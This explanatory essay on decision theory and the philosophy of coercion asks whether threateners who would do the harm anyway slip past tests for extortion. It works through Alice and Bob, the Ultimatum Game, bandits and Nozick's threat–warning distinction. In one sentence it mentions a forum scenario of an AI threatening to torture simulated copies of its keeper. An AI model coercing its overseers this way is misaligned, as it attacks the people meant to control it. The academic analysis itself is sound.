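# Threateners who want to carry out the harm: do they defeat tests for extortion?

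## Threats, refusal policies and the need to define extortion

Extortion is threatening someone to get something from them. Blackmail, strictly, is extortion in which the threat is to reveal information. LessWrong's *Blackmail / Extortion* page distinguishes the two, but writers on decision theory mostly use the words interchangeably. Extortion is a topic in both the philosophy of coercion, which is partly about what separates a threat from an offer, and decision theory, the study of what an agent with given beliefs and preferences ought to choose. Both fields bear on the familiar advice not to give in to blackmail, which people can follow only if they know which demands count as blackmail.

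Many accounts of extortion look at the threatener's reasons for making the demand. An ordinary extortionist has no use for the harm itself and would break the shopkeeper's window only because the shopkeeper might pay to prevent it. But some people enjoy breaking windows, some would break this one anyway for their own reasons, and an agent might make itself want to break windows because having that desire is profitable. The question of whether such agents defeat the usual definitions of extortion is hard to state without a few concepts and a numerical example.

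### Alice, Bob and the button

Decision theorists use a number called utility to measure how much an agent wants an outcome. Utility is different from money. The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) describes someone with no savings who must choose between a sure $1 million and an even chance of $3 million. The gamble yields more money on average. Her expected utility for each option is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. If $1 million has a utility of 1,000 for her and $3 million only 1,500, the sure million has the higher expected utility, 1,000 compared with 750. Things without a price can also have utility. For example, another person's ruin can have positive utility for someone who would like to see it.

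The running example comes from Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and for both of them utility equals dollars. Alice has a button that costs her $500 to press and wipes out everything Bob has. She says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Bob is the target and Alice is the threatener, a word that leaves open whether her demand is extortion. H is the harm to the target (10,000), c is the threatener's cost of carrying it out (500) and p is the demand (1,000). The default is what would happen if nobody could make or answer a demand. Alice would then have no reason to spend $500 on ruining Bob, and both would keep what they have.

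| Outcome | Alice, compared with the default | Bob, compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses | −500 | −10,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice does not press | 0 | 0 |

If Bob refuses, Alice has lost her chance of the $1,000, and pressing the button would cost her $500 and gain her nothing. If she does whatever is best for her from that point on, she won't press it, and Bob can ignore her if he knows this. Her threat therefore needs to be credible, meaning that Bob must think it likely enough that she would go through with it. If she would press with probability q after a refusal, Bob loses qH on average by refusing and p by paying, so in a single encounter he does better to pay whenever q is above p/H, which is one in ten. Alice can make her threat credible through commitment, meaning anything that will make her press even when pressing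 no longer benefits her. She might stake her reputation on it, build a machine that presses automatically, or carry out part of the threat at once.

If the threatener's commitment is firm enough, the cost c hardly matters. Stuart Armstrong (2010), in *The Blackmail Equation*, reports a model by the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which a baron blackmails a countess over their affair. Exposure costs each of them 100, and payment transfers 10 from her to him. The baron can adopt any of four rules: always tell, never tell, tell only if she pays, or tell only if she does not. He works out her best reply to each. She pays only under the last rule, which brings him 10, while the first three bring him −100, 0 and 0 respectively. So he adopts the last rule, and she pays. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace without changing the result, because he doesn't have to carry out the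 threat if she pays.

The model assumes that the countess takes the baron's rule as fixed while he works out how she will respond to it. They cannot both have a rule that the other takes as fixed. Readers of Armstrong's post immediately asked what stopped her from committing never to pay. One replied that whoever commits first wins; another denied that "first" means anything for agents whose source code already determines what they will do. Nobody in the thread settled the question, and Baumann finds no obvious solution even for two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. The threatener might foresee refusal and make no threat, or the target might foresee an unshakeable commitment and pay.

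### Why an agent might refuse

The everyday argument for refusal is that if Bob pays and others hear of it, they will threaten him too. Ten more demands at the same price would bring his bill to $11,000, more than he owned when Alice first spoke to him. If Bob is known for refusing, a threatener gains nothing by approaching him, and loses c if she carries out her threat. Baumann explains some governments' refusal to pay ransom to terrorists in this way, but insists that the policy is right because of the circumstances and not as a matter of principle.

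Bob can also make himself a less attractive target by being able to retaliate. Baumann gives him his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, her button in effect costs her $2,500 and him $11,000. Alice then risks $2,500, rather than $500, to gain the same $1,000.

All of this works through reputation and fear, and is consistent with any theory of rational choice. The theories disagree about one-off threats. Under causal decision theory, the standard view among academic decision theorists, an agent should choose the act with the best consequences, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) applies this theory to a case called Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1 million each.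 Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She predicts people perfectly, and she starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay. A causal decision theorist who finds the program running pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1 million, and the blackmailer started the program because she foresaw this. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) contains an earlier version with larger sums, in which a stock-trading AI must pay $100 million to stop a computer virus that would cost it at least $150 million.

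Logical decision theories choose the best policy given that others may predict it or reason about it. Functional decision theory, the version that Yudkowsky and Soares defend, has the agent ask which output of its decision procedure would go with the best outcome, taking into account the copy of that procedure in the blackmailer's head. If the output is "pay", the letter comes and the agent loses $1,000, whereas if it is "refuse", the letter never comes. So the agent refuses, and would refuse even with the letter in hand. But it does so only if the blackmailer rarely mistakes a refuser for a payer. If that happens 0.09% of the time, refusers lose $900 on average and payers lose a certain $1,000, so refusing is still better. Above an error rate of 0.1%, Yudkowsky and Soares have their agent pay. The threshold is p/H again, and it varies a good deal with the size of the demand. It would be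 10% for Bob and about two thirds for the trading AI.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper for a journal, thinks this advice is insane. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he argues that if a single payment of $1 would save you from ruin, and no future blackmailer would ever learn of it, then of course you should pay. You might have escaped the threat by being a different sort of person, but you are facing it now, and "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He admits that neither side can prove its view from premises the other would accept. Schwarz grants that blackmailers will less often target agents they know to be refusers, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a causal decision theorist would pay to bind herself to refuse before the blackmailer predicts her response. Both sides therefore see the value of being disposed to refuse, and disagree only over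 whether refusing is rational once that disposition has failed to prevent the threat.

Schwarz adds that an agent's preferences can give it the same protection. A causal decision theorist who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay her will refuse, and his refusal is rational under causal decision theory because it leads to the outcome he prefers. Vengefulness can therefore serve the same purpose as a commitment to refuse, and it could likewise take the place of a threatener's commitment to carry out the threat.

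However the target comes by this protection, it is only as good as the threatener's judgement. *Blackmail, continued* (2014) describes threateners who cannot read minds and are not perfectly rational. They threaten everybody, and those who refuse take the full punishment. A target surrounded by such threateners gains little from a refusal policy they cannot detect, and may sometimes do better to pay.

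In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer decides based on a prediction, before any letter is sent. In acausal extortion, the parties never communicate at all, and each only reasons about what the other would do. Bob works out that someone like Alice would punish him for not doing what she wants, and Alice works out whether Bob would follow that reasoning and act on it.

### Telling threats from trades

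Bob cannot refuse everyone who wants money from him, because then he could not buy food. The natural rule is to ignore threats and accept trades that leave both sides better off. Yudkowsky endorsed this rule in an early forum discussion about an AI that threatens to torture simulated copies of its keeper. It seemed obvious to him, but he was not sure how to derive it, because it relied on parts of the theory that nobody had yet worked out.

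One obstacle to a derivation is that, as Baumann observes, extortion and bargaining have the same payoff structure. Once Alice is committed, either Bob pays or she presses. If he pays, he is $9,000 better off than if she presses, and she is $1,500 better off. They are haggling over how to share a mutual gain. A locksmith who charges Bob $1,000 to open a jammed safe with $10,000 inside also leaves him $9,000 better off. Bob should hire the locksmith and, if the case for refusal is sound, refuse to pay Alice. But he cannot distinguish the two cases by comparing only the two outcomes still open to him.

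The Ultimatum Game raises the same difficulty, though it is less clear who is threatening whom. In a single round, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other either accepts the split or rejects it, in which case both get nothing. A responder who wants only money and decides after seeing the offer will accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this offers very little. If she knows that he will reject anything under $5, she does best to offer $5. But the responder has then committed, as Alice has, to doing something that hurts both players unless the other one hands over more money. Most people would call his commitment fair and Alice's extortionate. If a harmful, costly, conditional commitment were enough for extortion, the responder would be an extortionist, and so perhaps would anyone who announces that they ignore all threats.

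The locksmith and Alice differ in the default, which is what would happen without their involvement: Bob's money would stay in the safe without the locksmith, but in his pocket without Alice's demand. Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, describes blackmail as a situation where another agent's decision leaves you with two options, both worse for you than the default, and one of them suits the blackmailer. In trade, the default is the worse outcome. Nesov then asks why the default should be the point of comparison. By the time Bob hears the demand, the default is no longer going to happen, and it is not obvious why a rational agent should measure his options against an outcome he cannot have. If he should not, then sparing him looks like a favour, a "charitable gift of not blowing up your car". Nesov guesses that "blackmail" is only the name for how it feels when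 the mind recommends not cooperating. If so, the advice to refuse blackmail depends almost entirely on an intuition that nobody has explained.

The replies to Nesov show how much intuitions about extortion vary. One commenter imagined a bystander who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. This feels like blackmail, although the bystander threatens only to do nothing. Another reader took this to mean that the default is what the bystander ought to do, in which case defining extortion requires a theory of morality. A third suggested looking at what each party wants beforehand, since I want a threatener to pick someone else but a trader to pick me. This test fits Alice and the locksmith well, and it ties the definition to the incentives that made refusal attractive. However, Bob still needs to know what would have happened if Alice had not picked him.

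Baumann proposes that the default is what an agent would have done if it were just maximizing its own utility. Extortion is then a threat to leave the other party worse off than the default unless the threatener gets money, time or some other resource. He adds that carrying out the threat usually leaves the threatener worse off too, or at least no better off. The formal tests for extortion make this usual feature a requirement. Alice, as described, meets it because she would be spending $500 to ruin a stranger and getting nothing in return.

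Now suppose that Alice hates Bob, and that seeing him ruined is worth $800 to her. Pressing the button still costs $500, so she gains $300 by pressing it. She is now a sincere threatener, someone who, given her present preferences, would rather do the harm than leave the target alone unpaid. If she could not make a demand, she would press, so the default is now that Bob loses his money. Compared with that default, a payment of $1,000 not to press leaves Bob $9,000 better off and Alice $700 better off, which is a positive-sum trade by Baumann's definitions. One of Nesov's commenters took the opposite view of a similar case, holding that a man who enjoys blowing up cars and asks you for $10,000 to spare yours is blackmailing you, even though he would prefer to blow it up. Alice's words and Bob's possible $10,000 loss are the same as before, but it is now unclear whether Bob would be resisting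 extortion or turning down a bargain if he refused.

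## Three tests based on the threatener's reasons

Whether Alice's hatred of Bob defeats the usual definitions of extortion depends on what those definitions require. Three requirements are common. Most everyday cases meet all three or none, so the requirements are easy to mistake for a single idea.

- Costly-execution test: a demand is extortion only if carrying out the harm leaves the threatener worse off than the default.
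- No-influence test: a demand is extortion only if the threatener would not do the harm to a target she could not influence.
- Disvalue test: a demand is extortion only if the threatener would not do the harm to a target who did not mind it.

Each test gives a necessary condition for extortion. A demand that fails a test isn't extortion by that test, but one that passes might not be extortion either. Bob needs more than this, because he wants to know which demands to refuse as well as which he can safely consider.

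### The cost of carrying out the threat

The idea that carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off goes back at least to the Cold War. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the victim's choice or punish it. Punishing usually makes the threatener worse off, and may even be irrational, so the threatener has to find a way to make the threat plausible. Ellsberg treated this loss as a practical difficulty for threateners, whereas the costly-execution test makes it part of the definition of extortion.

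Stuart Armstrong, who reported the story of the baron and the countess, models extortion as a game tree. The threatener first either lets the default happen or makes a threat. If there is a threat, the target surrenders or resists. If the target resists, the threatener either carries out the threat or backs down. Armstrong calls this extortion only if the outcomes meet four conditions, and Alice meets them all in the version where she has no interest in Bob's ruin.

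| Condition | Purpose | Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender is the best outcome for the threatener | Otherwise the threat is pointless | Alice gets +1,000, her highest payoff |
| Surrender is worse for the target than the default | Makes it a true threat | Bob gets −1,000 instead of 0 |
| Execution is worse for the threatener than backing down, and worse than the default | Makes it a true threat | Alice gets −500 instead of 0 in either case |
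| Execution is worse for the target than the default | Turns a threat into extortion | Bob gets −10,000 instead of 0 |

The last condition matters because Armstrong thinks ordinary negotiations are full of threats too. Each side hints that it will walk away, but if it does, the other side is usually just back where it started. Bob, by contrast, would much rather that Alice had never been able to make a credible threat. Armstrong adds that whether something is extortion doesn't depend on how nice it is. You can extort fair treatment out of someone, and many civil rights boycotts would count as extortion, depending on where you put the default.

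The third condition contains two comparisons, which can give different results. Suppose Bob surprises a burglar in his house and sees her face. If she gives up and leaves, she will probably go to prison, so she would rather shoot him. Shooting him is still worse for her than never having broken in. She therefore fails Armstrong's condition, which requires her to prefer backing down, but she meets the costly-execution test, which compares the harm only with the default of never having broken in.

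A common variant of the test compares the harm with the threatener's best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is the most she can get without a deal. An extortionist does something worse for herself than that alternative in order to influence you. Alice's best alternative is to keep her $10,000, and pressing the button would leave her with $9,500. For the burglar, the answer depends on when we measure. Before the break-in, her best alternative is to stay at home, but once Bob has seen her, it is to shoot. If we measure at the later time, "your money or your life" stops being extortion as soon as the robber has made shooting her best alternative. This seems a good reason to measure from the default, before the threatener has done anything.

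### Whether the target can respond

The best-known version of the no-influence test comes from *planecrash*, a serial novel that Yudkowsky wrote with a co-author. Dath ilan, an invented civilisation in the novel, has a word that translates loosely as "threat", meaning one that you have reason to make only because you expect the other person to respond to it. Its government avoids enforcing laws with such threats by imposing only penalties that it would still have reason to impose after somebody had broken the law. Exiling a murderer can qualify because it protects everyone else even if it deters nobody. Crucifying people who don't pay their taxes doesn't qualify because it raises no money unless other people pay out of fear.

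The characters treat the concept as technical and believe that ideal agents would never make such threats in equilibrium, a situation where nobody could do better by changing only their own policy. Readers have had to reconstruct the definition from remarks like these.

A commenter on *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* had suggested much the same thing years earlier. On this proposal, the default is what the other player would do if they did not think of you as capable of responding to incentives. The commenter's example was a bystander who wants $1,000 to pull a child out of a pond. If he would have rescued the child had he thought you could not be moved to pay, his demand is blackmail. An agent that cares only about paperclips would have walked past, so the same demand from it is an offer of trade. It is odd that the person who would have saved the child for free is the one who counts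 as a blackmailer, but this follows directly from the idea that extortion depends on the threatener's reasons.

Another commenter objected that an agent incapable of responding to incentives is not well defined, because it is unclear what the agent would respond to instead. The test is easier to apply if we imagine a specific obstacle. Suppose Bob is deaf and cannot read, and Alice knows this. She would save her $500 and leave him alone, so being able to communicate with her makes Bob worse off, whereas he benefits from being able to communicate with a car dealer.

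For an agent who simply maximises her own payoff, the no-influence test and the costly-execution test usually give the same answer, because she won't harm someone who can't respond if doing so leaves her worse off. The tests can still disagree. If pressing the button left Alice neither better nor worse off than the default, her demand would fail the costly-execution test. It would meet the no-influence test, assuming she doesn't press buttons for no reason, because she would have no reason to press it if Bob couldn't respond.

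A protection racket is a more serious case. Suppose Bob refuses, Alice spends $500 to ruin him, and a neighbour who hears about it pays her $1,000. She is then $500 better off than in a default where nobody could make demands. By the costly-execution test this isn't extortion, although it is how a successful extortionist would operate. The no-influence test handles the case better. Alice would not have ruined Bob if he had never had the chance to pay, because the neighbour would then have learned nothing from his ruin about what happens to people who refuse. A defender of the costly-execution test could exclude whatever Alice earns by frightening other people, but then the test would depend on her reasons and not just her costs.

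### Whether the target minds

Some readers of *planecrash* define a threat differently. They say you threaten someone when you would purposefully minimise their utility function, which means aiming for the outcomes they like least. One reader asked what "purposefully" could mean for an agent that is just running its source code, and another proposed that it means doing something on condition that the other party disvalues it.

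They discussed the example of an interstellar highway. If you build it through an inhabited planet because that is the fastest route, you aren't purposefully minimising anyone's utility, however much the inhabitants hate it. You are if you build it there only because the inhabitants hate it, and would have gone around the planet if they had wanted the highway there.

This is the disvalue test. It removes Bob's dislike of the harm but keeps his ability to respond, while the no-influence test does the reverse. Usually a threatener needs both, because she influences Bob through something he dislikes. But suppose a shopkeeper parks her lorry across Bob's usual road so that he will have to drive past her shop, and offers to move it for $50. Her demand fails the disvalue test, because she would park there even if Bob enjoyed the detour. It meets the no-influence test, because she wouldn't bother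 if nothing could change his route. Spite, an intrinsic motive to frustrate what somebody else wants, can produce the opposite result, because a spiteful agent may pick on people who mind the harm even if they can't do anything about it.

### An ordinary threat and an ordinary sale

All three tests give the expected verdict on Alice as long as she doesn't want Bob ruined. Pressing the button would cost her $500 compared with the default. She wouldn't press it if Bob couldn't pay her. And if Bob didn't care about money, the threat wouldn't influence him, so she would have no reason to spend $500 on it.

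*Ultimatum game*, a page that sets out Yudkowsky's analysis of bargaining, gives the example of a seller whose used car is worth $5,000 to her and $8,000 to the only interested buyer in town. Suppose the buyer, Bob, offers $4,500, and she answers that she will keep the car unless he pays $6,000. Keeping it would leave her no worse off than the default, in which she never dealt with Bob. She would also keep it even if she knew that he would never raise his offer, and even if he didn't mind going without it. Her demand therefore fails all three tests for extortion, and Bob can treat it as an offer to trade.

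This verdict depends on Bob's offer being below what the car is worth to her. If he offers $5,300, selling would leave her $300 better off. But the sale creates $3,000 of value in total, so she may well refuse in the hope that he will offer more. If she were certain that he wouldn't, she would take the $5,300. She is therefore withholding the car only to influence him, which means that ordinary haggling meets the no-influence test.

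### Rejecting an unfair offer

*ultimatum game* treats the $5,300 offer as equivalent to offering $1 out of $10 in the Ultimatum Game. In the threatener's role, the responder demands $5, and the harm is that he will reject anything less. If he couldn't communicate this demand and took whatever he could get, the proposer would offer $1 and keep $9. Relative to that default, his demand meets all four of Armstrong's conditions. If the proposer gives in, the responder gets $5, his best outcome, and the proposer loses $4. If the responder rejects the offer, he loses $1 and the proposer loses $9.

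The verdict changes if the default is that nobody plays, because rejection then leaves both players where they began. The default in a given case can be hard to determine. But the no-influence test has the same result with either default, as long as the responder would take the $1 from a proposer who could not have offered more.

Real people seem to behave somewhat like this. In one set of results, responders accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. Responders are far more likely to accept $2 when they know the experimenter has barred the proposer from offering more. According to the page, this finding comes from Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), and a distaste for unequal outcomes alone can't explain it. It fits the idea that people reject low offers to discourage them, though it would also fit a taste for punishing proposers who chose to be mean.

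The disvalue test is harder to apply. One reader who tried it got stuck because both players care about the money by definition, and it is unclear what an unfair split would be if only one of them did. If we apply the test anyway, a proposer who doesn't care about money has no reason to raise her offer to avoid a rejection. The responder would gain nothing by giving up $1, so he would accept. His usual policy of rejecting therefore meets this test as well.

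Something similar happened at a financial technology company. The employee who wrote *Probabilistic Negotiation* had recently been promoted and wasn't especially likely to leave, but wanted an accurate performance rating. The employee told the boss the chance of staying under each outcome: 100% for the top rating, 90% for an average one, 70% for a below-average one, and 50% for a formal improvement plan. The rating was average, so the employee rolled a ten-sided die, and stayed.

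If quitting would have been a real loss, as it seems to have been, this was a costly harm whose purpose was to influence the boss, who took it well. A commenter warned that in most workplaces it would permanently damage trust, and earn you a reputation for playing nasty games when you don't get your way. The question was still open in July 2026, when someone linked to the post from a discussion titled *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*

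### Replies that appeal to fairness

Yudkowsky's own responder decides what he thinks is fair, say $5, and accepts that or anything better. He accepts lower offers with a probability just small enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. If she offers $4 to keep $6, he accepts about 83% of the time, so she can expect $4.98, slightly less than the $5 she would get from an even split. According to the passage quoted in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, the purpose is to prevent either side from profiting by distorting its own estimate of what is fair, not to retaliate.

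This policy is much gentler than rejecting everything under $5, which would leave two people with nothing because one thought $5 was fair and the other thought $4.99 was. But it doesn't get around the tests. Compared with always accepting $4, it lowers the responder's expected payoff from $4 to $3.32 and the proposer's from $6 to $4.98, and the responder accepts this loss only because the policy affects what people offer him. If all that matters is whether someone accepts a loss to impose one on someone else in order to influence people's behavior, the responder is still making a threat.

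The other reply is to change the definition so that demanding a fair share never counts as a threat. A responder who insists on half leaves the proposer with as much as both players could expect on average if they were rational and cooperated. An extortionist tries to get more than that. The three tests don't include this idea, because they concern the threatener's reasons, not the size of the demand. The new definition also contradicts Armstrong, who thinks it is possible to extort fair treatment.

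One way to build fairness into the definition is to use the fair split as the default. If the default is $5 each, a proposer who agrees to the responder's demand loses nothing, so Armstrong's second condition fails and the responder isn't making a true threat. The proposer who offers $1 looks like the aggressor, because she has left the responder with two options that are both worse than $5. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* treats the responder similarly, which puts the responder in Bob's position, not Alice's. It presents refusing blackmail and refusing a $4 offer 17% of the time as consequences of one systematic theory of rational choice, whereas economists might see two separate cases of useful irrationality.

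It is hard to say what is fair without already knowing who is threatening whom. One standard candidate is the Shapley value, which gives each player their average contribution to what the group achieves. When two players can get nothing without each other, it gives them half each, which works well for splitting $10 that belongs to nobody.

Under equal division, Alice has no claim to any of Bob's money if we start from the default, because they have created nothing together to divide. If we start instead from what happens when they fail to agree, with Alice committed to pressing the button, an agreement saves them $10,500 between them. To split that equally, at $5,250 each, Bob would pay Alice $4,750, so her demand for $1,000 is generous by this standard. Someone could also define fairness in terms of bargaining power, in which case her button would itself entitle her to a share.

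So fairness tells us where to put the default in the Ultimatum Game, but in Alice's case we have to know the default before we can say what is fair. We have no derivation to settle the matter either. *ultimatum game* says that nobody has produced a formal solution from scratch for two players who both use logical decision theory. It argues instead that a shared idea of fairness would be stable once people had it, much as a Schelling point (an option that people converge on because each expects the others to) is stable whatever made it stand out.

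### Nesov's doubt

Nesov would have predicted roughly these difficulties, because he suspected that "blackmail", like "rudeness", expresses our disapproval without identifying a particular kind of decision problem. He was especially sceptical that anyone could tell blackmail from trade by looking at the payoffs.

One commenter on his post tried to do this for games with a single equilibrium. They called a player who makes a credible threat "too pushy" if the threat leaves that player better off, and the other player worse off, than in the equilibrium. This works for Alice, because without threats she doesn't press and Bob doesn't pay, and her threat takes $1,000 from him. But the commenter admitted they had no idea how to handle games with several equilibria, such as bargaining games. The Ultimatum Game has many, because any split is an equilibrium if the responder's policy is to reject anything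 lower.

Another suggestion in the thread was that you are being blackmailed when you would accept a loss in your current situation to make that situation less likely to arise. Bob risks $10,000 by refusing because being someone who refuses makes it less likely that anyone will threaten him. An objector pointed out that this describes blackmailers too. Someone who threatens to set off bombs that would kill both parties is also accepting a terrible outcome to make it less likely. The reply was that a blackmailer can also choose not to make a threat, and so can change how good the alternatives are as well as how likely they are. The objector asked for a worked example but didn't get one.

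The three tests avoid part of Nesov's challenge because they don't rely on payoffs alone. The no-influence and disvalue tests depend on what the threatener would have done to a different target, which is a fact about her and may well be definite. Bob has good reason to care about the no-influence test in particular, because if influence is the only purpose of the harm, the threatener has no reason to harm a target who is known to refuse and whose punishment would not frighten anyone else.

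But this is also true of the responder in the Ultimatum Game. If he rejects low offers only to influence proposers, then a proposer who could convince him that she will never offer more than $1 would get her $9. She can use the test to learn that stubbornness would work on him, just as Bob can use it to learn that refusal would work on Alice. But the test doesn't settle whether she ought to be stubborn, and most people would want to treat the two cases differently on that question.

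## Harm the threatener would do in any case

All three tests for extortion require that the threatener do harm in order to influence the target. Much of the harm people do to each other is instead a by-product of something else they want, and they would do it whether or not anyone could pay them to stop.

A commenter in an online discussion of extortion and trade compared two cases in which Bob complains to his neighbour about noise. In the first, the neighbour says he loves loud music and didn't mean to disturb anyone, and offers to turn it down for $10. In the second, he says he plays the music so that people will pay him to stop, and asks for $10. In both cases, Bob can either put up with the noise or pay $10 for silence. The commenter called only the second demand extortion, because that neighbour would have no reason to make noise without the prospect of a deal.

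Suppose the music lover gets $6 worth of enjoyment from an evening of loud music, and quiet is worth $25 to Bob. If Bob pays him $10 for quiet, the music lover is $4 better off and Bob is $15 better off. The music lover meets none of the three tests for extortion. He would play the music even if Bob couldn't respond, and he would play it if Bob enjoyed it. Playing it is also the default, so it doesn't leave him worse off than the default. The other neighbour, who doesn't enjoy the music and would pay $2 for the electricity to play it, meets all three tests.

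A real neighbour might like his music fairly loud and turn it up further once he learns that Bob pays. We then have to apply the tests separately to the extra volume.

### A lender and some bandits

Suppose Bob has resolved to ignore threats, and his mortgage lender writes that it will repossess his house if he stops paying. The lender would do this because selling the house recovers the loan. It would do the same to a borrower who had vanished and couldn't read the letter, or to one who was glad to be rid of the house. The letter therefore meets none of the tests, and Bob would be foolish to treat it as extortion.

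The verdict depends on the house being worth repossessing. Suppose its value has collapsed, so that repossessing it would cost the lender $5,000 more than the sale would bring in, and the lender would do it only to make Bob pay. The same letter would then meet all three tests. Yet Bob agreed to this arrangement when he took out the loan, and he probably couldn't have borrowed the money otherwise. Unlike Armstrong's victims of extortion, he benefited from the lender's power to threaten him.

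Readers of *planecrash* discussed a case in which bandits tell farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. Suppose the harvest is 100 sacks, and the wounds and deaths the bandits would suffer in a fight are as bad for them as losing 60 sacks. Killing the farmers and taking everything would still leave the bandits 40 sacks ahead. They would do this even if the farmers shared no language with them or didn't mind dying, because they want the wheat. One reader concluded that the demand isn't a threat in the technical sense, and that the people of dath ilan would give in to it.

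| Threatener | What happens by default | Gain from doing the harm | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour who loves the music | Music plays | $6 | None |
| Neighbour who plays it for money | Silence | −$2 | All three |
| Lender, house covers the loan | Repossession | Recovers the loan | None |
| Bandits, fight costs 60 sacks | They kill the farmers | 40 sacks | None |
| Bandits, fight costs 120 sacks | They pass by | −20 sacks | All three |

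So all the tests can classify "half your wheat or your life" as an offer to trade. The bandits want 50 sacks instead of 40, the farmers want to live, and a deal gives both sides what they want. Killing the farmers would be a way to get the wheat, not a way to influence them, and the tests detect only influence. Oddly, this means the tests count the strong gang's demand as trade and the weak gang's as extortion. The weak gang's demand would also count as trade if better armour halved its losses in a fight.

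The verdict can also depend on when we measure. Suppose the strong gang has to spend 45 sacks' worth of supplies to reach the village. If it expects to fight, it stays at home, because the expedition would lose it 5 sacks. If it expects the farmers to pay, it sets out, because it would gain 5. Once it reaches the gate, the supplies are gone, and killing the farmers is again worth 40 sacks to it. The demand therefore meets none of the tests if we measure at the gate, but it meets all three if we measure before the journey, because the bandits came only for the payment. As with the burglar, the earlier measurement seems better.

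### Threats and warnings

Philosophers of coercion call an announcement of harm that would happen anyway a warning rather than a threat. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which started most of the modern debate, draws this distinction. In the simplified version of his account given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q out of an action when P announces a consequence that would make the action less desirable, Q believes this, and Q refrains partly to make the consequence less likely. These conditions could also be met if P only pointed out a loose rock above Q's head. Nozick therefore requires that, in a threat, part of P's reason for deciding to bring about the consequence is that it makes the action worse for Q.

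His example is an employer who announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. *Coercion* (2026), a teaching handout on the essay, distinguishes four versions of this example, which we can compare with the three tests.

| What the employer prefers if the union wins | Why the employer announces it | Nozick's category | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying open | To deter the workers | Threat | All three |
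| Indifferent | To deter the workers | Threat | No-influence and disvalue |
| Closing | To deter the workers | Warning, but disputed | None |
| Closing | Only to inform them | Warning | None |

The disputed version matters most here because the employer truthfully announces the closure, but only to change the vote. Nozick compares a teacher who tells a lazy student that he is going to fail. She hopes to make him work, but she wouldn't fail him for that purpose. For Nozick, only her motive for failing him could make this a threat. A critic can reply that this distinction is unstable if people may use true announcements to pressure each other. Still, Nozick seems to identify the motive that matters to the workers' decision. If the employer prefers to close, the workers can't keep the business open by gaining a reputation for ignoring such announcements.

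Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, also distinguishes threats from warnings by whether the speaker creates a situation for the target or reports one that already exists. For example, L does M a favour by telling M that N plans to beat M up if M does a certain thing. The strong bandits could claim to be doing much the same. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, holds that a threat is meant to change the conditions under which the other person decides, and the bandits' words add a way for the farmers to survive.

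But L had nothing to do with N's plan, while the bandits are announcing their own. Anderson thinks threats typically wrong people by using a power to harm them, and that this power often rests on what similar threateners have done before. The bandits are using that power whether or not they would have attacked without making a threat. On this account, telling the truth about what they would have done anyway doesn't make them innocent messengers.

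### The slave owner's offer

Nozick saw that it matters what we compare a proposal with. Philosophers call this the baseline, here called the default. He imagines a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave performs some service.

As Kiener explains in *Coercion*, the owner's proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, because the slave expects a beating and now has a way to avoid it. If the baseline is what morality requires, the proposal is a threat, because nobody should beat or own him. The costly-execution and no-influence tests give the same result as the expected baseline, because beating the slave leaves the owner no worse off than on any other morning, and he would do it to someone who had no service to give. The result of the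 disvalue test depends on why he beats people, since he might do it precisely because they mind.

When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses whichever one the target prefers, so the slave faces a threat. Michael Gorr objected that if the target's preferences matter in these cases, it is unclear why they shouldn't matter in every case. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people would like to get wages without working and electricity without paying. If those preferences set the baseline, an employer who fires shirkers and an electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay would both be coercing people.

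The philosopher Alan Wertheimer uses a moral baseline throughout. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the target worse off than he ought to be, often because the threatener would violate the target's rights. The proposal is coercive only if the target also has no reasonable choice but to give in. This account deals with both the bandits and the slave owner. A commenter in the discussion of noisy neighbours made a similar point by comparing a woman who will kick and scratch anyone who grabs her purse with a child who throws tantrums until he gets a toy. Both make trouble for people who don't do what they want, but the commenter called only the child an extortionist, because the woman is keeping something that is already hers.

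Some philosophers have looked for a baseline that makes the slave owner a threatener without relying on a theory of rights. David Zimmerman imagines someone who offers a destitute islander a job at starvation wages while preventing anyone on the island from building boats. He compares the offer with what the islander would have without this interference, and counts it as coercive. The slave owner likewise keeps his slave from going somewhere better. According to a companion handout, *Coercion* (2026), Harry Frankfurt uses a "subtraction baseline", partly because a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected without threatening them. If we subtract the merchant, his customers have no goods at any price, but if we subtract the bandits, the farmers have all their wheat. This baseline sorts most of the cases well, but Bob would have silence without the music lover,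 so on a simple reading the music lover, an amiable man with a loud stereo, also counts as a threatener.

The expected baseline isn't a plain matter of fact either. In the Cuban missile crisis, one of Armstrong's examples, the Americans took the default to be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets thought it was that countries could station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default was arguably nuclear war, and almost nothing either side demanded could count as extortion compared with that.

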